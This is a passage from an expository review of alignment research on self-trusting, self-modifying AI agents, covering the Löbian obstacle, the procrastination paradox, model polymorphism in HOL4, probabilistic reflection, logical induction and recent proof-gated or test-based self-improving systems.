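When the theory proves a statement about κ, an agent using the theory may conclude only that the statement holds for κ − 1. Suppose an agent may act only if it has proved that its action is safe for κ steps. Its successor starts one step later and has to prove the same thing about its own action. From the successor's proof, the first agent can conclude only that the successor's action is safe for κ − 1 steps. This is enough, because the first agent has already used one step. The theory can't prove any upper limit on κ, so the agent can't justify an action that leads to disaster at a particular later date.

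A later variant, from an online discussion, gives the agent a device that always returns "yes" to the query "is κ greater than n?" The goal then need not mention κ, but the agent can procrastinate again. The variant's author suggested preventing this by requiring a *semicontinuous* utility function. Roughly, if the histories in a series match a given history for longer and longer, the given history must be worth at least as much as the limit of their values. The button goal violates this condition. Histories in which someone first presses at step 10, 100 or 1,000 are all worth 1, but they match the history in which nobody presses for longer and longer, and that history is worth 0. With the discounting above, later presses are worth less and less, so the condition holds. The author also tried to replace κ with infinite ordinals, but later found an error in the proof.

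### Model polymorphism in HOL4

Fallenstein and Kumar, in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, built a version of the technique in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic. They call the logic they work in *outer HOL* and the description of that logic within itself *inner HOL*. Kumar and others had already shown that whatever inner HOL proves is true in all its models. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote about 1,800 lines of code that construct a model in which a given statement means the same in inner HOL as in outer HOL. If inner HOL proves the statement, it is true in this model and therefore in outer HOL.

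This step requires a strongly inaccessible cardinal that can't be assumed in the inner proof. If the inner proof uses one such cardinal, outer HOL needs a second, larger one. By Gödel's theorem, outer HOL always needs stronger assumptions than inner HOL.

Fallenstein and Kumar's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an update. If the replacement mechanism never changed, the designers could verify it once. The problem is harder if an update can also change the mechanism, including the proof checker. They write "Safe t v" to mean that system v and the updates it permits behave safely for t updates. "LCA t" means that there are t nested strongly inaccessible cardinals. The initial system v₀ installs an update v only with a proof in inner HOL that, for every t, LCA t implies Safe t v.

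Take t = 2. The designers want to show that v₀, its update v and v's own update w all leave the file alone:

1. They verify v₀'s own behaviour directly. It remains to show Safe 1 v for every update v that v₀ would accept.
2. Any such v comes with a proof that covers all values of t. For t = 1, it shows that LCA 1 implies Safe 1 v.
3. To conclude that Safe 1 v is true, outer HOL needs one more inaccessible cardinal than the proof assumed, so it needs LCA 2.
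4. Therefore LCA 2 implies Safe 2 v₀.

Trusting the proof required one extra cardinal, but installing v used up one of the two updates, so the numbers of cardinals and updates match again. The conclusion about v₀ has exactly the form that v₀ requires for its updates. Whoever writes v can therefore use the same argument about w. The proof for w gives Safe 0 w from LCA 0, and trusting it requires LCA 1, so LCA 1 implies Safe 1 v. The proof must cover every t at once, but it uses a slightly different model for each value, hence the name *model polymorphism*.

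To conclude that v₀ is safe for any number of updates, the designers have to assume LCA t for every t. They could get this by assuming, in addition to ZFC, that a *Mahlo cardinal* exists. This is a still larger infinite size with infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals below it. Fallenstein and Kumar call this a much stronger assumption, though not an uncommon one in set theory.

The goal must also be expressible as a condition on the first t steps, for every t. "Nobody ever overwrites the file" qualifies, because it means that the file survives the first t updates for every t. "Someone presses the button eventually" doesn't qualify, because requiring a press within t updates for every t would force a press before the first update. Fallenstein devised an extension that uses infinite ordinals to handle some goals of this kind, in which the agent must do something eventually but can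 choose the deadline later. Model polymorphism is not restricted to Π1 goals, as the descending sequence is, because the condition for each t need not be decidable by a finite calculation.

### From a proof to a working agent

The external reviewer for Open Philanthropy knew of no earlier system that supported an arbitrarily deep tower of such reasoning in a general-purpose, machine-checked logic. But the reviewer noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had apparently not built an executable proof checker inside HOL, which a self-updating program would need. They had no case study either, so the operating system remained an illustration. The reviewer warned that the method might fail at scale in ways that were hard to predict.

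Some difficulties had already appeared, and MIRI reports that the most important ones came from HOL's polymorphism, its use of variables that stand for types. For instance, a statement that mentioned the type used as the universe of sets led the software to assume that this type was smaller than itself.

A $36,750 grant supported the next stage. In *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (2016), Kumar proposed implementing toy agents to find out how hard the pen-and-paper solutions were to carry out. The setting was Botworld, a grid world whose robots can inspect, build, destroy and reprogram one another. By January 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein had formalised Botworld, designed a suggester-verifier agent and proved part of its correctness, but they had not finished the library for model polymorphism (*Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, 2017).

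The agent's proofs had to include definitions of Botworld, the utility function and the polymorphism machinery, and the 2015 software slowed disproportionately as the number of definitions grew. The agent also had no verified way to run a suggester it received as data, so Kumar and Fallenstein spliced the suggester's code into the agent's program. They estimated that building a self-improving Botworld agent would take another four person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the tools it relied on.

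In Creighton's 2019 interview, *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, Kumar said that a theorem about several steps of self-reflection would be a massive undertaking. The team had built much of the infrastructure and better understood what the theorem and a prototype would require, but had completed neither the theorem nor the prototype. Amin has since argued in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in verification and large language models makes it worth returning to systems that must provide proofs for their self-modifications. Most of that progress came after Kumar and Fallenstein's estimate.

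## Do these problems arise for agents that do not reason by proof?

Fallenstein and Soares noted that the argument for never pressing the button requires only that an agent trust its successor's reasoning enough, whether or not that reasoning uses proofs. They thought much of their analysis would probably carry over to agents that don't use proofs. Their main evidence was a system of probabilities that Christiano and others had designed to get around the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein found that the system is subject to the procrastination paradox.

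### Probabilities about probabilities

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a consistent formal language with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true". Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz tried using probability in place of truth, and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

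Their system gives every sentence φ a probability P(φ). The language also has a symbol for P, so some of its sentences are about the system's own probabilities. The following principle holds for every φ and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

The system is therefore certain of its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but not necessarily of their exact values. This gap prevents a contradiction. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 1". If P(G) were 0.7, the system would be certain that P(G) is below 0.8. It would then be certain of G, so P(G) would be 1, not 0.7. The same happens with any value below 1, so P(G) must be 1. If the system were certain of this exact value, it would be certain that G is false. But it is certain only that P(G) is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on, which is compatible with G.

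According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano had the idea of using a fixed-point theorem to prove that such a P exists. The proof does not give a way to compute P.

Now suppose that each agent in an endless line presses the button unless P gives at least 99% to "some later agent presses it". The paradox returns:

1. Suppose that for some agent *n*, the probability that a later agent presses is below 99%.
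2. The probability that an agent after n+1 presses can't be any higher, so it is also below 99%.
3. By the principle above, the system is certain that this probability is below 99%.
4. By the agents' rule, the system is then certain that agent n+1 presses.
5. So the probability that some agent after *n* presses is 100%, which contradicts step 1.

The probability is therefore at least 99% for every agent, and no agent presses the button. As with the unsound theories in the button story, the system is consistent because the press can happen at a nonstandard time, which never arrives.

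It is also doubtful that the system solves the problem it was meant to solve. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a post from a MIRI summer workshop, lists it as unknown whether the system passes the Löbian obstacle. The principle above is a fact about P stated from outside the system, but an agent must itself believe something like it to trust a copy of itself. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that if P satisfies the principle, it must assign probability zero to the claim that P is coherent and obeys an inner version of the principle. This result is much like Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

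### Reflective oracles

A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. Given a program and a number p, it reports whether the program outputs 1 with probability above p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents a program from making the oracle wrong by doing the opposite of its answer. An agent with a reflective oracle can evaluate successors that use the same oracle.

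A short argument from 2015 shows that these agents can procrastinate too. Let Bₙ be a program that outputs 1 if agent *n* or any later agent presses the button. Agent *n* must press if Bₙ₊₁ has a probability below 1 of outputting 1, and otherwise it may press or wait. Suppose some Bₙ had a probability below 1 of outputting 1. Then so would Bₙ₊₁, so agent *n* would press and Bₙ would be certain to output 1, which contradicts the assumption. The oracle therefore has to treat an eventual press as certain, whatever the agents do. The agents can consistently all wait, although, unlike in the probabilistic logic, nothing forces them to.

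Fallenstein suggested allowing only goals for which sufficiently late actions make little difference, a condition that discounting meets. Randomness also helps. If every agent has at least a 1% chance of pressing the button, whatever it concludes, then with probability 1 some agent eventually presses it, after at most 100 steps on average. The belief that a later agent will press is then true. But this is little use for urgent tasks, since at exactly 1% there is about a 90% chance that nobody presses in the first ten steps.

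### What logical induction adds

In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them with more computing time. The probabilities are like prices in a market where a ticket for a true statement eventually pays 1. The method ensures that no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

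One consequence is a form of self-trust. Let Pₙ be the probabilities on day *n* and Pₘ those on a later day. Roughly,

Pₙ(φ | Pₘ(φ) > p) ≥ p

Conditional on a later version of a logical inductor giving φ a probability above 80%, today's version gives φ a probability of about 80% or more. Otherwise a trader could keep profiting from the difference between the two prices. This is a probabilistic counterpart of the trust assumption in the 2014 model. Because this trust is only approximate, Löb's theorem doesn't make it contradictory.

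This removes much of the first failure, but not all of it. The errors shrink to zero in the long run, but there is no guarantee about any particular rewrite. The result also applies to later versions of the same method, which have had more time to compute, and not to a successor with a new design.

Self-trust does not rule out procrastination either. Suppose each agent waits if it assigns at least 90% probability to a later agent pressing the button. It knows that the next agent will either press the button or assign at least 90% probability to a press after that. By self-trust, it should then assign roughly 90% or more to a later press, which is enough for it to wait. Three years after logical induction appeared, *Embedded Agency* (2019) still listed Vingean reflection as a major open problem.

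### Reasons to think the problem is not important

In an online exchange with Fallenstein, a critic with experience in program verification argued that an agent can simply choose successors that are easy to check. The agent could divide the states of the world into finitely many groups and list every move between groups that the successor might cause. If no sequence of these moves reaches a bad group, the successor is safe. Engineers use such methods successfully on fairly complex programs.

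The method respects the Vingean principle, since no one has to predict which moves the successor will make. But someone must be able to describe the possible moves in advance. Fallenstein answered that the first AI can't do this for the millionth version, because a much smarter AI will have built that version on principles the first doesn't understand. The first AI can only argue that each version builds safe successors because it reasons correctly about them, and the Löbian obstacle blocks this argument.

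The critic also found it unintuitive that human reasoning would run into such an obstacle, and wanted concrete examples. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into it, but doubted that such reasoning is reliable enough. If a computer emulation of a person's brain made a billion changes to itself while trying to keep its values, Fallenstein expected it to either fail or stop early for lack of confidence. Fallenstein knew of no way except formal proof to reach the confidence needed for most of the changes.

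The arithmetic partly supports Fallenstein. If the risks are independent, keeping the total risk near 1% over a billion changes requires a risk of about one in 100 billion per change. But the obstacle then depends on the agent needing extreme confidence in each change. An agent that makes fewer changes, or can reverse its mistakes, needs less confidence in each one.

Two of Open Philanthropy's internal reviewers were also sceptical in 2016. One thought that probabilistic reasoners would probably avoid the problem if they judged their own reliability by the kinds of evidence humans use. In an example from the workshop post, an agent proves a difficult theorem, writes it in a notebook and reads the note a week later. A purely logical agent can conclude that it once proved the theorem, but Löb's theorem prevents it from concluding that the theorem is true. A person who has found ten mistakes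 in a thousand earlier notes can be about 99% confident that the theorem is true. However, this kind of evidence is weakest in the case that matters most for Vingean reflection, a new successor much smarter than its parent, because nobody has such a record for it.

The same reviewer expected developers to train systems to reason well and find out by experience how reliable they are. The reviewer also endorsed an essay on stable self-improvement in which Christiano argued that a human-level reasoner would handle the problem as an ordinary case of deciding under logical uncertainty.

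The other reviewer expected AI systems to rely on heuristics and use logic only when it helps. For a theorem-proving AI, this reviewer suggested both the finite ladder and a modular design, in which the agent may improve a component as long as it keeps certain fairly weak properties.

### Soares's reply

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, accepted much of this. He wrote that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be logic-based, and that the systems MIRI had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than humans do. He also agreed that principled probabilistic reasoning would most likely not run into analogous problems. This position is weaker than the claim in the 2014 paper that problems of this type would likely matter in some form for future AI.

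Soares defended the research on other grounds, arguing that existing theories of good reasoning have gaps in how they deal with long computations, especially when the computation is the reasoner's own program. MIRI used logic to study these gaps because it is the main tool mathematicians have for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7". Soares thought the failures of self-reference were often easy to fix one at a time, but he wanted to understand their cause. MIRI was not planning to run agents that reason in arithmetic while simply refusing to give them a tall enough hierarchy of theories. It had also tried a modular approach and found that it didn't help.

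Soares responded to the point about heuristics by arguing that if they approximate a method that wouldn't work, they probably won't work well either. This argument is weaker than the rest of his reply. A theory that fully trusts itself is inconsistent, yet a finite ladder of a million theories approximates that trust and works for a million rewrites. Heuristics also need not approximate proofs, and Soares himself cited people's ability to more or less trust themselves as evidence that self-trust is possible. He made a better, narrower point that anyone designing heuristics that reason about themselves needs to know which kinds of self-reference are reliable. Logical induction shows that theoretical work can help answer this.

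Soares thought the real disagreement was mostly about how hard it is to align smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and how easily basic research can change which kind of AI comes first. If alignment is possible without that understanding, the Löbian obstacle may matter little in practice.

### Research on self-trust since 2025

Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport keep the 2014 model's expected utility but drop its proofs and its fallback policy. They start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents use *updateless decision theory*, which means they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning their situation.

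One version of the agent chooses a plan for all situations at once. If only outward behaviour affects utility, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because any plan with self-modifications has the same results as some plan without them. But the agent does all its thinking in advance, which conflicts with the Vingean principle.

A more realistic version of the agent chooses each action separately, without knowing its other choices, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses twice between a green and a red button, and gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. If it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it does better to choose red. To prove that this agent doesn't want to modify itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that such coordination failures don't occur. They find this unsatisfying, because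 the agent's trust then comes from an assumption that its decisions are good.

They also try an assumption called "faith in joint argmax". Roughly, the agent expects a choice it works out later to be at least as good as any it could force now. This restates the 2014 model's trust assumption in terms of expected utility. The theorem also requires logical omniscience, which again lets the agent foresee its later calculations. *Tiling Without Omniscience* proposes a weaker condition, which lets the later choice fall short as long as the average shortfall goes to zero as the agent learns. Rare large mistakes would still be possible.

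These theorems give conditions under which an agent has no reason to change itself, not conditions under which it may build something smarter. In the project description *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski identifies self-trust as the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modifications.

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) studies an agent that is still part of its environment but has unlimited computing power and does not reason by proof. The agent uses a reflective oracle to predict its own actions as well as its observations, and it plans only one step ahead. It can learn, for instance, that radiation in a certain room corrupts its decisions. AIXI would instead keep returning to the room, each time planning to behave properly.

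The drawback is that the agent may trust itself too little. In one of Wyeth's examples, an agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but isn't sure that it will choose to swim once it has jumped in. Suppose that arriving is worth 1, staying put 0.8 and drowning 0. The agent jumps only if it is more than 80% sure that it will swim, and it can't find out whether it would swim without jumping.

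Wyeth tried to prove that an agent does nearly as well as possible if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing by the same rule. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't normally take, and he doubts the theorem is true as stated. Even a repaired version might not cover Vingean reflection, since Wyeth considers reflective oracles a reasonable model for reasoning about agents of similar or lower intelligence.

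### Testing changes or proving them safe

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 coding agent that rewrites its own code, tests new versions on programming tasks instead of requiring proof. The Löbian obstacle can't stop this system or the Huxley-Gödel Machine, because neither needs a general argument that a successor is trustworthy. Endless procrastination isn't a problem either if a version's rating comes from measured results, since some descendant must solve the tasks. But testing gives much less assurance than a proof.

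Amin's 2026 paper returns to proofs and keeps much of the suggester-verifier design. A person, a language model or a search procedure proposes a change, and a "gate" admits it only with suitable evidence. In the main example, the system being changed is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and the evidence is a proof that the proof checker Lean has verified. A change may add new behaviour but must preserve what already works. The gate lets the interpreter evaluate (2 3 4) as a multiplication, giving 24, because (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result.

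Amin drops expected utility, so the proofs are about what the interpreter does with programs, not whether a change serves a goal in an uncertain world. The system can also change the gate, but only through another gate one level up. Lean's small proof-checking kernel stays outside the system, so no version has to prove that the kernel is sound, but the designers have to trust it. A system that tried to replace the kernel would face the Löbian obstacle again.
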